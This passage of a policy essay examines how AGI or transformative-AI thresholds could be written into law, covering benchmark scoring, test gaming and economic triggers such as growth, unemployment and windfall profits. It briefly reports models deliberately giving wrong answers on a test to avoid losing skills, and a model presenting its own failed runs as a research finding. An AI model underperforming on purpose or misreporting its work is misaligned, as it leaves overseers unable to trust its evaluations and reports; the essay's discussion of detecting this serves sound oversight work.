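The definition consists of task descriptions and has no official test. Anyone can grade a system by hand using the best tests available at the time, and Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat success on a particular dataset as necessary but not sufficient. This flexibility should help the definition last, but it also means two honest graders can give the same system different scores. A company that wanted to stay below a legal threshold would look for the grader who gave the lower score.

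Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are a choice too. Keeping a musical beat earns one point, the same as planning, while calculus earns two. One standard version of the theory includes sixteen abilities, among them touch, smell and movement, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory ones that are missing from the list. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), by contrast, assigns half of its own generality score to sensory and motor ability, so a system with perfect reasoning and no body would get 50 per cent.

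In August 2026 the website of *A Definition of AGI* still showed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, published in November, relied on the same results. The 57 per cent figure is therefore for a model more than a year old. Even an updated total would miss some of the progress since then, because GPT-5 already scored ten out of ten for mathematics on a syllabus that stops at calculus. A later model could prove a famous conjecture and still score no higher.

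Hendrycks and colleagues also define several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. "Pandemic AI" could engineer new infectious pathogens, and "Cyberwarfare AI" could run sophisticated campaigns against power grids or financial systems.

### How the choice of average changes the verdict

A system could score 100 per cent in nine of the ten domains and zero in long-term memory storage. The arithmetic mean of its scores would be 90 per cent. The geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, would be zero because one of the scores is zero. If a law set the threshold for AGI at 80 per cent, it would cover this system if it used the arithmetic mean but not if it used the geometric mean.

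Hendrycks and colleagues give nearly the same example as a warning. They say that a system with a total of 90 per cent but no memory storage would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile beside the total. Their own threshold of 100 per cent avoids the problem, because a system can reach it only with full marks in every area, whichever mean the tester uses. But a law with that threshold would exempt a system that excelled at everything except musical rhythm. Most drafters would want a lower threshold, and they would then have to choose which mean to use.

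The table keeps nine scores at 100 per cent and changes only the score for memory.

| Memory score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 90.1% | 63.1% | 1% |
| 10% | 91% | 79.4% | 10% |
| 50% | 95% | 93.3% | 50% |

Missing memory barely lowers the arithmetic mean, but the geometric mean is very sensitive to scores near zero. The outcome of a legal dispute over whether a system has no memory or almost none could therefore change its total by 63 points.

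*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) combines scores using a range of averages instead of one, each set by an exponent. The tester raises every score to that power, averages the results and then reverses the power. An exponent of 1 gives the arithmetic mean, one close to 0 gives roughly the geometric mean, and −1 gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati then averages the means for all exponents from −1 to 1. Under this method, GPT-4's score falls from 27 per cent to 7, and GPT-5's falls from Fourati's starting figure of 58 per cent to 24.

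Those totals depend on a technical detail that might surprise a court. Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number so that the calculation still works. This is why GPT-5 has a geometric mean of 16 per cent in Fourati's results, although a true zero for memory would make it 0. In the example above, a floor of one millionth of full marks would lift the geometric mean from 0 to 25 per cent.

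Fourati also noted that 24 per cent was close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a puzzle test on which two versions of the model scored about 10 and 18 per cent. The comparison was weak evidence, because a puzzle test can hardly confirm that a system lacks long-term memory.

Other critics would change more than the average. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to treating intelligence as a flat checklist and to testing a system only once. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) replaces the single total with a separate threshold for each family of tests, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and takes the system's worst result in each family. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) sets similar numerical gates. Its gate for "Self-Improving AI", for example, includes a week of continuous improvement in at least one field.

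Separate thresholds suit a legal rule better than any average because the drafter can give a reason for each one. But they create a loophole if the rule covers only systems that pass them all. A developer could stay below the memory threshold by leaving out long-term memory, then let customers add it later. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that this memory might be a separate module. The rule should therefore require testing with any add-ons that users could easily attach. Where the concern is a specific danger, one dangerous ability should be enough to trigger the rule, whatever the system's other scores.

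### Learning new skills: the ARC-AGI tests

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC tests, defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) call generalisation to novel tasks the essence of intelligence. Chollet rejects skill at a known task as a measure of intelligence because a developer can prepare a system for it in advance.

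In the first test, ARC-AGI-1, the system is given a few pairs of coloured grids. It must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply that rule to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2 uses harder puzzles in the same format. ARC-AGI-3 puts the system into simple turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal.

The scoring of the games comes closest to Chollet's definition. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the test's technical paper, testers count the actions a system takes to finish each level on its first exposure to the game, including those it spends exploring. They compare this count with a human baseline and score the level from 0 to 115 per cent. A game's score is a weighted average of its level scores, and the total is the average across all the games, which cannot exceed 100 per cent. About 500 members of the public played the games to provide the baseline,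 according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who finished it.

| Test | Early results | Best result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | GPT-3, 0% in 2020; GPT-4o, 5% in 2024 | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Best models, 3% in May 2025 | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, below 1% in spring 2026 | 100%, or 81.2% in the standard set-up |

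The early figures come from Chollet, quoted in Willison (2024), from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), and from The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. The latest are from ARC Prize's *Results* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In December 2024, Chollet and colleagues still described ARC-AGI-1 as unbeaten after five years. ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent on it in September 2026. In a separate run at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels.

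ARC Prize called this a major milestone but did not call the model AGI. When it launched the test, it warned that a top score would not prove a system was AGI. It also points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. It plans to release ARC-AGI-4 early in 2027, with tasks that require new ideas.

On ARC Prize's position, failing an ARC test is evidence that a system is not AGI, but passing doesn't establish that it is. That is reasonable for a research programme, but someone drafting a trigger needs a test that settles the matter when a system passes. Chollet's approach is more useful as a warning. If a model learns new skills quickly, a regulator who has checked it for a list of dangerous skills should worry more about those not on the list.

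### Claims that AGI has arrived

Most of the announcements from 2025 and early 2026 that Toner collected came before the ARC-AGI-3 results. People who make such claims often reason that current systems outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd replied in April 2026 that AI was still weaker than human experts at some especially important skills, such as novel research and leading a company. Todd cited GPT-5's score of 57 per cent on the psychometric definition and added that the best models could not finish a Pokémon game made for children. But by July, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had beaten Pokémon FireRed and solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics.

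In September the consultancy Forrester announced that AGI had arrived. Its *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* argues that GPT-6 Astra meets a definition the firm had published 13 months earlier, and that the industry keeps extending its own definitions to avoid admitting that AGI is here. Forrester deserves some credit for setting a criterion in advance and sticking to it, but the criterion is low. Forrester describes this stage, the first of four, as AI that is effective "within a specific domain and under close supervision", which many people would call narrow. The firm also concedes that current models do not adapt to a user's preferences over months or build up shared context as a colleague does.

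The mathematical results of autumn 2026 are better evidence for the claim than anything available when Todd wrote. OpenAI's AI solved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with an outside force included. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been the most famous open question about prime numbers for well over a century. The objection that AI cannot do novel research no longer holds, at least in mathematics.

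Yet the same generation of models shows gaps that would be strange in a person. According to Faisal, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when it had to rely on its own notes between moves, and the best model in that set-up scored 81.2 per cent. People with no special skill at puzzles can solve all the games. ARC Prize's organisers think AI can now work exhaustively through open problems that have been stated formally, but has yet to show it can invent new ideas.

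Both camps can accept all these facts, which describe jagged capabilities at their most extreme. Aguilera Briones recalls a similar dispute in 2023, when researchers reported "sparks" of AGI in an early version of GPT-4. People largely agreed on what the model had done but not on whether it counted as AGI.

### What goes wrong when a test becomes a trigger

Researchers use tests to learn about a model, but once a result has legal consequences, the developer has a stake in it. The developer would prefer a low score if passing brings a licence requirement, and a high one if passing releases it from a contract or supports its share price. A drafter should work out which score the developer would prefer before choosing a test, because the tricks for lowering a score differ from those for raising it.

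Training a model for a specific test raises its score on that test. Chollet disclosed that OpenAI had trained its o3 model on the public practice puzzles for ARC-AGI-1 before the model's record score in December 2024. This broke no rule, since the puzzles exist for practice, but it makes the result harder to compare with that of a person who has never seen such a puzzle. A more troubling case is FrontierMath, a set of math problems that take professionals hours. o3 answered more than a quarter of them, and Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reports that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to the test data.

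The best remedy is to keep some tasks secret. ARC Prize keeps a set of games hidden so that nobody can memorise them, and Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to rephrase questions or use similar but distinct ones. But testers who run a model on the developer's own computers reveal the questions to the developer, so those questions are no longer secret. An official test therefore needs a steady supply of new tasks written by a body other than the developer.

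Hidden questions offer less protection against deliberately low scores, whether the developer or the model is responsible. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. AI models can also change their behaviour during a test, without instructions from their developer. In 2024 Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, let several models find a document stating that a high arithmetic score would lead to the removal of their arithmetic skills. Some, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then deliberately gave wrong answers.

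No single test deals well with deliberate underperformance. Testers can mix obvious tests with tasks that resemble ordinary work and look for inconsistent results, such as a model that fails simple exercises but uses the same skill to finish a longer job. They can also briefly train a copy of the model on the skill, since a model that was only pretending may improve suspiciously fast. The law can help by giving testers access to the model itself and by penalising developers that arrange a poor result. Even with these measures, a low score is weaker evidence that a model lacks a skill than a high score is that it has one.

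Tools and effort can matter as much as the model. OpenAI tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by turning on two settings, one that kept the model's earlier reasoning and one that condensed long conversations. In ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that passes the model the task and stores its notes, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5 per cent at low effort and 62.7 per cent at maximum effort. With the harness that uses OpenAI's own features, it scored at least 96.7 per cent at every effort level.

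Suppose a statute applied to any model that scored at least 75 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100 per cent with its provider's features switched on and 70.3 per cent in the standard harness. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scores 97.5 and 49.8 per cent. Both would be covered in the first setup and exempt in the second, while Claude Fable 5.2 would be covered even in the standard harness. The same product could therefore be regulated or unregulated depending on a setting the statute did not specify.

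A safety rule should use the strongest set-up that a determined user could assemble, because such a user will not keep to the standard one. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, and a regulator could do the same to keep comparisons fair. The strongest set-up also improves after a model is released. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an open-source model that reached 87 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 76 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 with limited hardware and no internet access. Frieder attributes the results to many small choices in design and training rather than to any single component. A model that scores below a threshold at release may therefore exceed it later through other people's work, so the rule should provide for retesting.

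A test is saturated when so many systems reach the top that it no longer separates them. This is a nuisance to researchers, but it can do more harm to a law that uses the test as a threshold. If a legislature had decided in December 2024 to regulate any model that scored 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, the target ARC Prize had set for its competition, the law would have covered almost no models at the time. Of the 38 entries that ARC Prize listed between June and November 2026, 31 scored above 85 per cent, including a version of Alibaba's Qwen with only 27 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The law would now apply to most new models, even though it was meant for a few exceptional ones.

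Tests can be revised periodically, as testing firms already do. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes how Artificial Analysis, which publishes an index of model performance, replaced three tests that the best models had largely mastered. A legal test has to be revised more formally, because companies need to know the standard before they build. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* suggests publishing one key threshold in advance for each audit period, and a statute could do the same while leaving the choice of tests to regulations. Revision should not excuse dangerous systems because they have become common. A skill that was dangerous when one model had it may be more dangerous when thirty do, so its threshold should stay where it is.

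A test can also fail to measure the ability it is named for. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Science News that "There's nothing about ARC that's general". José Hernández-Orallo of the Universitat Politècnica de València suspected that the first version might measure only image recognition, because earlier language models did well on similar problems when researchers described the grids in words. A model with plenty of computing power could also generate many answers and pick the one that fitted best. A result from 2026 strengthens these doubts. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards, scored 35.69 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. That is about twice the figure Fourati gives for GPT-5 Pro, which is clearly the more general model.

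Exams designed for people also reveal less about AI systems than about people. A person who passes the bar exam can usually do many things that the exam leaves out, because these abilities tend to go together in people. It is much less safe to infer this about an AI system whose abilities are uneven. David Rein, a computer scientist at METR, said in early 2025 that benchmark results help to compare models but "do not tell us much about capabilities in the real world".

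A varied set of tests is better than a single exam, provided that the tests resemble the activity that worries a rule's drafters. The Remote Labor Index, for instance, gives AI agents real freelance projects. For a rule about cyberattacks on hospitals, testers could build a copy of a hospital's network and see whether the system can break into it.

### Testing before release

Despite these faults, a developer or regulator can test a capability before a system's release. ARC Prize, for example, published o3's test results in December 2024, and Science News still described the model as unreleased early the next year. Nobody could have measured o3's effect on employment then, because almost nobody had used it.

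ARC Prize's runs of GPT-6 Astra on the hidden games cost about $17,000 to $50,000 each, which a large developer can afford. Tests in biology or cybersecurity need expert staff and take longer, but they too can finish before customers have access.

A positive result on a capability test is stronger evidence than the tests' faults might suggest. Whether a puzzle test measures general intelligence matters when a rule is about general intelligence. But if the rule is about breaking into protected networks, and a system breaks into a realistic copy of one it has never seen, the regulator knows the system can do what the rule is meant to prevent and can still block its release. The benchmark's name and whether the system behaves differently when tested hardly matter in that case.

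## Defining the threshold by economic effects

Capability tests can establish that a system is able to do a job. A finance minister worries instead about whether people are losing their jobs and who is getting the money. Several economic definitions of advanced AI measure ability, even though they seem to address that worry directly, so a drafter who borrows one should know whether it measures ability or economic effects.

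### What the economic definitions measure

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. This definition uses the economy only to select the tasks, so a system could meet it as soon as it was trained, before anyone had earned money from it. In the same document, OpenAI predicts that AI will have "broad societal impact before AGI", so impact cannot mark AGI's arrival.

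A court would struggle to apply almost every word of this definition. "Highly autonomous" excludes a system that needs constant direction, even if it could cost many people their jobs. "Outperform" could mean better, faster or cheaper. "Most" needs a unit, such as hours, wages or jobs. Much paid work is manual, so software without a body would qualify only if computer work made up more than half of the total.

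The charter also commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. This commitment applies before AGI exists, because it would be too late to stop competing once another project had succeeded. It therefore depends on a forecast, and the charter gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition. The details are left to case-by-case agreements, so OpenAI and the other project would still have to agree on the odds.

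heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) notes that the company's newer principles deal more with present problems than with a future AGI. The 2018 wording survives elsewhere, though, and Sarma and colleagues use something close to it as their main definition.

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by its realised effect. AI has to bring about the transformation, not merely be able to. According to Sarma and colleagues, forecasters often quantify this effect, for example as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth or the automation of a substantial fraction of cognitive labour. In 2021 Karnofsky described a "Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement", meaning AI that can carry out research by itself. A laboratory could test for this ability before release, but it leads to a transformed economy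 only if nothing else holds progress up, such as slow clinical trials or a shortage of factories.

In *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence*, Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone (2022) objected that people were using "transformative AI" for changes of very different size, and they proposed three levels. Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one part of society, such as warfare or education. Transformative AI could change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI could cause a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. All three definitions concern potential effects. Karnofsky's "transformative" corresponds to their "radically transformative", so a drafter who took the term from one source and its definition from the other would set the wrong threshold.

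A simpler threshold is a rate of economic growth. METR's briefing lists growth of 10 per cent a year in world output, which it traces to a remark by Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. It also lists a profit test of $100 billion. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* says the company expects AI to make double-digit growth possible. Such growth can be measured only after it happens, so testing a model cannot show whether the threshold has been met.

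Thresholds based on the share of labour automated are ambiguous, because "automate" can mean that AI could do the work or that it does. For example, METR's briefing defines AGI as AI that "automates" nearly all non-physical work, which a judge might take to mean work that employers have already handed over to AI. The definition must refer to ability, since the briefing later says that AGI may or may not cause mass unemployment, depending partly on how fast firms adopt it.

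| Definition | What it measures | Usable before release? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Ability, on tasks chosen by economic value | Yes, with tests of the work |
| Karnofsky's transformative AI (2016) | Realised effect | No |
| Karnofsky's research-automating AI (2021) | Ability | Yes |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's three degrees | Potential effect | Yes, if someone makes the prediction |
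| World growth of 10 per cent a year | Realised effect | No |
| Half of all labour "automated" | Ability or realised effect, depending on the reading | Only if it means "could do" |

### The gap between ability and effect

The Remote Labor Index, which Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, comes close to testing what OpenAI's charter describes, at least for computer-based work. It consists of 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, in fields such as architecture, video production and game development. Marketing AI Institute's *New Benchmark Shows AI Agents Perform Poorly When Automating Real Jobs* puts the total at over 6,000 hours of human work, worth more than $140,000. Human judges compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's as at least as good.

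The best agent completed 2.5 per cent of the projects at launch. *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, a mid-2026 article in HCAMag, a magazine for personnel managers, reported that the figure was still below 5 per cent and had "barely moved". By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 41.3 per cent at high effort, according to results released with Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A minister who saw no urgency because of the summer article would have been relying on a badly outdated figure by the end of autumn.

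Even so, the 41.3 per cent figure measures ability rather than economic impact, because no freelancer lost a contract as a result of the test. The projects come with a complete brief and all the files, and the index excludes work that involves talking to the client or working with a team.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has run a test closer to ordinary employment, in which it gives models its own staff's work and grades the results as it would a colleague's. In October 2026 it tried six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two best models met 65 per cent of the grading criteria on average. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts this as failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces if a person had submitted it. When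 GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it limited answer length so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing, then reported these blanks as a key finding about the models it was testing.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round reached the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

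Hong and colleagues think this explains much of the gap between AI's test scores and its economic impact. Somebody has to read work that is 65 per cent right, find the mistakes and fix them, which may take nearly as long as doing it from scratch. The employer saves time mainly when it can stop checking. Epoch has reached that point with basic charts. Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, so Epoch dropped the task from the test and partly automated that step of its daily work. If other employers do the same, a model could improve from 30 to 65 per cent with hardly any effect on employment, then from 95 to 100 with a large one. A trigger based on realised effects might therefore show nothing for several years and then give very little warning.

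In software too, where AI use has gone further than in most fields, output has risen much less than activity. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Yang found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and that downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. The gap between the first two figures is less surprising given that coding is only part of the work. A team might spend a third of its time writing code and the rest on planning, reviewing and testing. If AI lets it write code 2.8 times as fast, a project that took 100 days takes about 79, and the team can release 27 per cent more software in a year. Even if writing code took no time, releases would rise by only half unless AI also sped up the other work.

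A rule that took effect once AI had "doubled the output of the software industry" would be in force if officials measured output by the amount of code, but not if they measured it by releases or downloads. Of the three, downloads probably come closest to measuring what the public gains.

Some of the gap is due to how people use AI. OpenAI calls the gap a "capability overhang" and says its typical power user uses seven times as much "thinking power" as its typical user. The company earns more when customers use more, so it has an interest in attributing the gap to habit. Epoch's results suggest that many customers have good reasons not to use AI more.

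### How fast the numbers arrive

An economy that grows at a constant annual rate doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + rate) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. At 10 per cent, the economy doubles in 0.693 ÷ 0.0953, or about 7.3, years.

| Growth a year | Time to double |
|---|---|
| 3% (roughly the recent world rate) | 23.4 years |
| 10% | 7.3 years |
| 30% (a tenfold acceleration) | 2.6 years |

The world economy has not grown as fast as 10 per cent in any year on record. But a threshold also has to specify how long the growth must last. Suppose AI raised American growth to 10 per cent from 1 January 2027. The government would normally publish its first estimate for the whole year near the end of January 2028, almost 13 months after the faster growth began. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about the same length of time. If the rule required three years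 of such growth, to rule out a temporary rise, the economy would be a third larger before the rule applied.

Quarterly figures come sooner, about a month after the quarter ends, but they are much noisier. US output grew at an annual rate of more than 30 per cent in the third quarter of 2020 because businesses were reopening after the first wave of the pandemic.

Statisticians also revise their estimates for years as tax records and surveys come in. In January 2009 the first official estimate showed the American economy shrinking at an annual rate of 3.8 per cent in the previous quarter. Later revisions put the fall above 8 per cent. An error of that size would decide whether a 10 per cent threshold had been met, so legislators would have to choose between the first estimate and a later one. The first is timely but may prove wrong after duties have come into force. Waiting for the annual revision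 adds further delay, during which developers may release several generations of models.

### Was it AI?

A country could meet a growth threshold for transformative AI without having advanced AI, because growth has many causes. China's economy grew by more than 10 per cent a year for much of the 2000s without it. In 2016 Ireland's statistics office revised growth for the previous year from 7.8 to 26.3 per cent, largely because multinational companies had moved assets such as patents to the country. Few people in Ireland saw their own wealth rise by a similar proportion.

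AI can also raise growth without doing any useful work, because building a data centre counts as output even if its computers achieve nothing. An investment bubble could therefore set off a growth trigger just as a real transformation of the economy would. The economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of American growth in the first half of 2025, though it made up only 4 per cent of the economy. He added that the rest of the economy would probably have grown more without the boom, since interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* lists finance that expands faster than realised productivity among the risks of AI.

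Researchers can do better by comparing similar workers who do and don't use AI. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard did this in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), linking surveys of workers in 11 Danish occupations to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect of chatbots on either. But a trigger can't rely on even careful studies like this one, because few countries have records as complete as Denmark's and the chatbots it covers are now several generations old. Comparisons between firms can also miss effects on everyone at once, such as a fall in the going rate for translation.

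Another option is to ask employers about job losses from AI. In March 2025 New York State added a question about automation to the form that companies file before large layoffs, and for months afterwards no company ticked the box. Some may have had nothing to report, but blaming AI for layoffs invites bad publicity that companies can avoid by blaming the economy. Other firms may exaggerate AI's role because they would rather tell investors that they are becoming more efficient than that they are losing customers. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large companies report AI-related job losses every quarter. The reports would be useful evidence but a weak basis for a trigger that cost the reporting companies money.

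### A share of what?

A threshold such as "half of all economically valuable work" requires a way to measure the total. The Remote Labor Index shows on a small scale how the choice of measure changes the result. In 2025, the agent that completed 2.5 per cent of the projects would have earned little more than 1 per cent of the fees, because it succeeded at cheaper projects.

Tests of economically valuable work sample the economy in different ways. APEX-Agents, reviewed in Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, takes its tasks from investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Its makers used language models to make the tasks harder, and Epoch AI finds it unclear how closely the results still resemble ordinary work. The research firm SemiAnalysis built a test of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design and quantitative trading, and deliberately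 left out government and real estate. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to choose fields by their share of GDP, because AI's impact is so uneven.

That is a sensible way to follow the best models but a poor basis for a threshold about "most" work, since government and real estate together make up about a quarter of American output. GDP shares are also an imperfect way to weight work. Much of the real estate figure is rent that statisticians assume homeowners pay to themselves, which involves no work, so wages are a better weight if the rule is about workers.

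Whether the threshold is defined by tasks or by jobs matters just as much. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) defines AGI as AI that is as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks people do on a computer. Mollick judges that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there, but acknowledges that the definition leaves a lot out, because using a computer is only one task among many in most jobs. If AI could do 60 per cent of every employee's tasks in an office of ten, it might replace six people, or it might replace nobody and give all ten more time for other work, such as meetings.

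AI's measured share of the economy's work also depends on which prices are used, because work tends to become cheap once machines can do it. Suppose households spend half their money on legal and software services and half on personal care. AI takes over all the legal and software work and cuts its price by 90 per cent, and people go on buying the same amounts. For every $100 they used to spend, they now spend $5 on legal and software services and $50 on care. AI does half of the economy's work when measured at the old prices but only about 9 per cent at the new ones, even though every legal and software worker has lost their job. If those workers find no other work, output has not grown, so a threshold based on growth would not be met either.

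Well over half of American workers were farmers in 1850, and machines have since taken over most of what they did. Measured against the jobs of 1850, machines passed the halfway mark long ago, but a threshold based on current work would have moved as that work changed. A drafter who uses a share of work should therefore fix the list of jobs and their weights at a stated date, for example by using the wages paid in each occupation in 2025, and say who may update them.

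### What output statistics miss

GDP counts what people pay for. A family that drafts a will with a free chatbot, instead of paying a lawyer $500, reduces measured output by $500 even if the will is just as good. The value that GDP misses can be large. In online experiments published in 2019, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up various free services for a year. The typical answer for search engines was about $17,500. These answers were partly hypothetical and people may exaggerate, but the true value is surely far above zero.

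Changes in quality are hard to record too. If a doctor who uses AI finds a cancer a year earlier and charges the same fee, the statistics still record one consultation. They also record one if a company replaces a good adviser with a bad chatbot at the same price. Statisticians adjust for quality in goods such as computers, where they can compare speed and memory, but this is much harder for advice or teaching.

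Official productivity figures can fall before they rise when firms adopt a major technology, a pattern that Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) call the "productivity J-curve". Firms spend years retraining staff and reorganising, and much of this investment does not count as output. A threshold based on measured productivity would therefore be furthest from being met early in the transition.

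### Worker support and taxes

These faults matter much less when a rule addresses the effects themselves. A government can pay a laid-off worker a few months late and make up the difference. It can also stop the payments if the alarm was false. And it cannot tax profits that nobody has earned. Labour policy can therefore wait for observed effects, as Sarma and colleagues propose.

In April 2026 OpenAI published proposals along these lines. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported plans for a public wealth fund and fast-response social programmes. OpenAI invited comments and had received more than 400 by June, according to its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). The proposal most relevant to a drafter is a safety net that would expand "when AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds" (OpenAI, *20 Ideas for AI-Era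 Industrial Policy*). According to The Decoder, it would include more flexible unemployment benefits, rapid cash assistance and training vouchers, which would start automatically and end when conditions stabilised.

*Preparing for AI's economic impact*, which Anthropic published in October 2025, also matches policies to the size of the economic shock. It suggests training grants in almost any scenario. For moderate job losses, it suggests aid for displaced workers and perhaps a tax on AI use, and for fast and severe losses, it suggests sovereign wealth funds.

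The phrase "AI-driven" in OpenAI's proposal brings back the problem of attribution. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* describes a paper by Will Raderman and Alex Mechanick, who want Congress to expand programmes for all unemployed workers, including those who cannot prove that AI took their jobs. American experience supports this approach. In 1962 Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance for workers who lost their jobs to imports, but required proof that tariff cuts were the main cause. No group of workers qualified until 1969. A support programme should therefore respond to unemployment regardless of its cause.

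The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a rule of this kind for recessions in 2019. The government would send payments to households when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rose at least half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. Suppose unemployment has been steady at 4.5 per cent, and AI then raises it by 0.4 points a month, roughly the pace of early 2009, to 4.9, 5.3 and 5.7 per cent. The trigger is an average of 5.0 per cent. The average is 4.9 after the second month and 5.3 after the third. Officials would know within about a week of the third month's end. By then about two million more Americans would be out of work, but their first payments could arrive while many still had savings.

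Unemployment crossed Sahm's threshold in the summer of 2024 without a recession, partly because immigration had increased the number of people looking for work. An error like that costs a support programme a few months of payments. The rule also needs a fallback for missing data, since a government shutdown kept the United States from publishing an unemployment rate for October 2025. It needs a second measure too, such as the share of people aged 25 to 54 in work, because the unemployment rate leaves out anyone who has given up looking.

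Triggers based on realised effects still have to be enacted before those effects appear. Sarma and colleagues point out that benefit systems and retraining programmes take years to build, and that retraining may fail altogether if AI takes over a wide range of office work so quickly that no comparable jobs appear. Axios' *OpenAI proposes new AI doom scenario* (2026) judged that many of OpenAI's ideas would become politically viable only if disruption were severe enough to reshape American political coalitions. If so, Congress will be willing to pass those ideas only when it is already late. An automatic trigger is one way round this, because legislators can vote in advance for help that costs almost nothing unless the losses occur.

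A slower problem is that governments collect much of their revenue from wages, so they would lose money if AI shifted income from workers to the owners of capital. OpenAI proposes to move taxes towards capital "as labor income evolves". The natural measure of that change is the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood likewise divide tax policy into stages. Governments would rely more on consumption taxes as AI displaces labour, and would later tax autonomous AI systems themselves.

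The labour share is a poor signal that transformative AI has arrived. It fell by several points in the United States after 2000, long before today's AI, and economists still disagree about why. Statisticians also have to guess how much of a shopkeeper's income is pay and how much is profit. But a tax law could use the labour share without anyone having to declare that transformative AI had arrived. For example, it could raise the tax rate on capital by half a point for every point that the labour share fell below 55 per cent. A small error in the statistics would then cause a small error in the tax.

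### The Windfall Clause

A private contract can use the same kind of sliding scale. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies bind themselves in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits for the benefit of humanity. Profits are measured against gross world product, the output of the whole world economy. A company gives up little by signing while it thinks such profits are unlikely, but it would have a strong reason to refuse once it was earning them.

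Payments rise in bands, like an income tax. Suppose that world output is $120 trillion and a company earns $3 trillion in a year.

| Band of profit | Rate | Payment |
|---|---|---|
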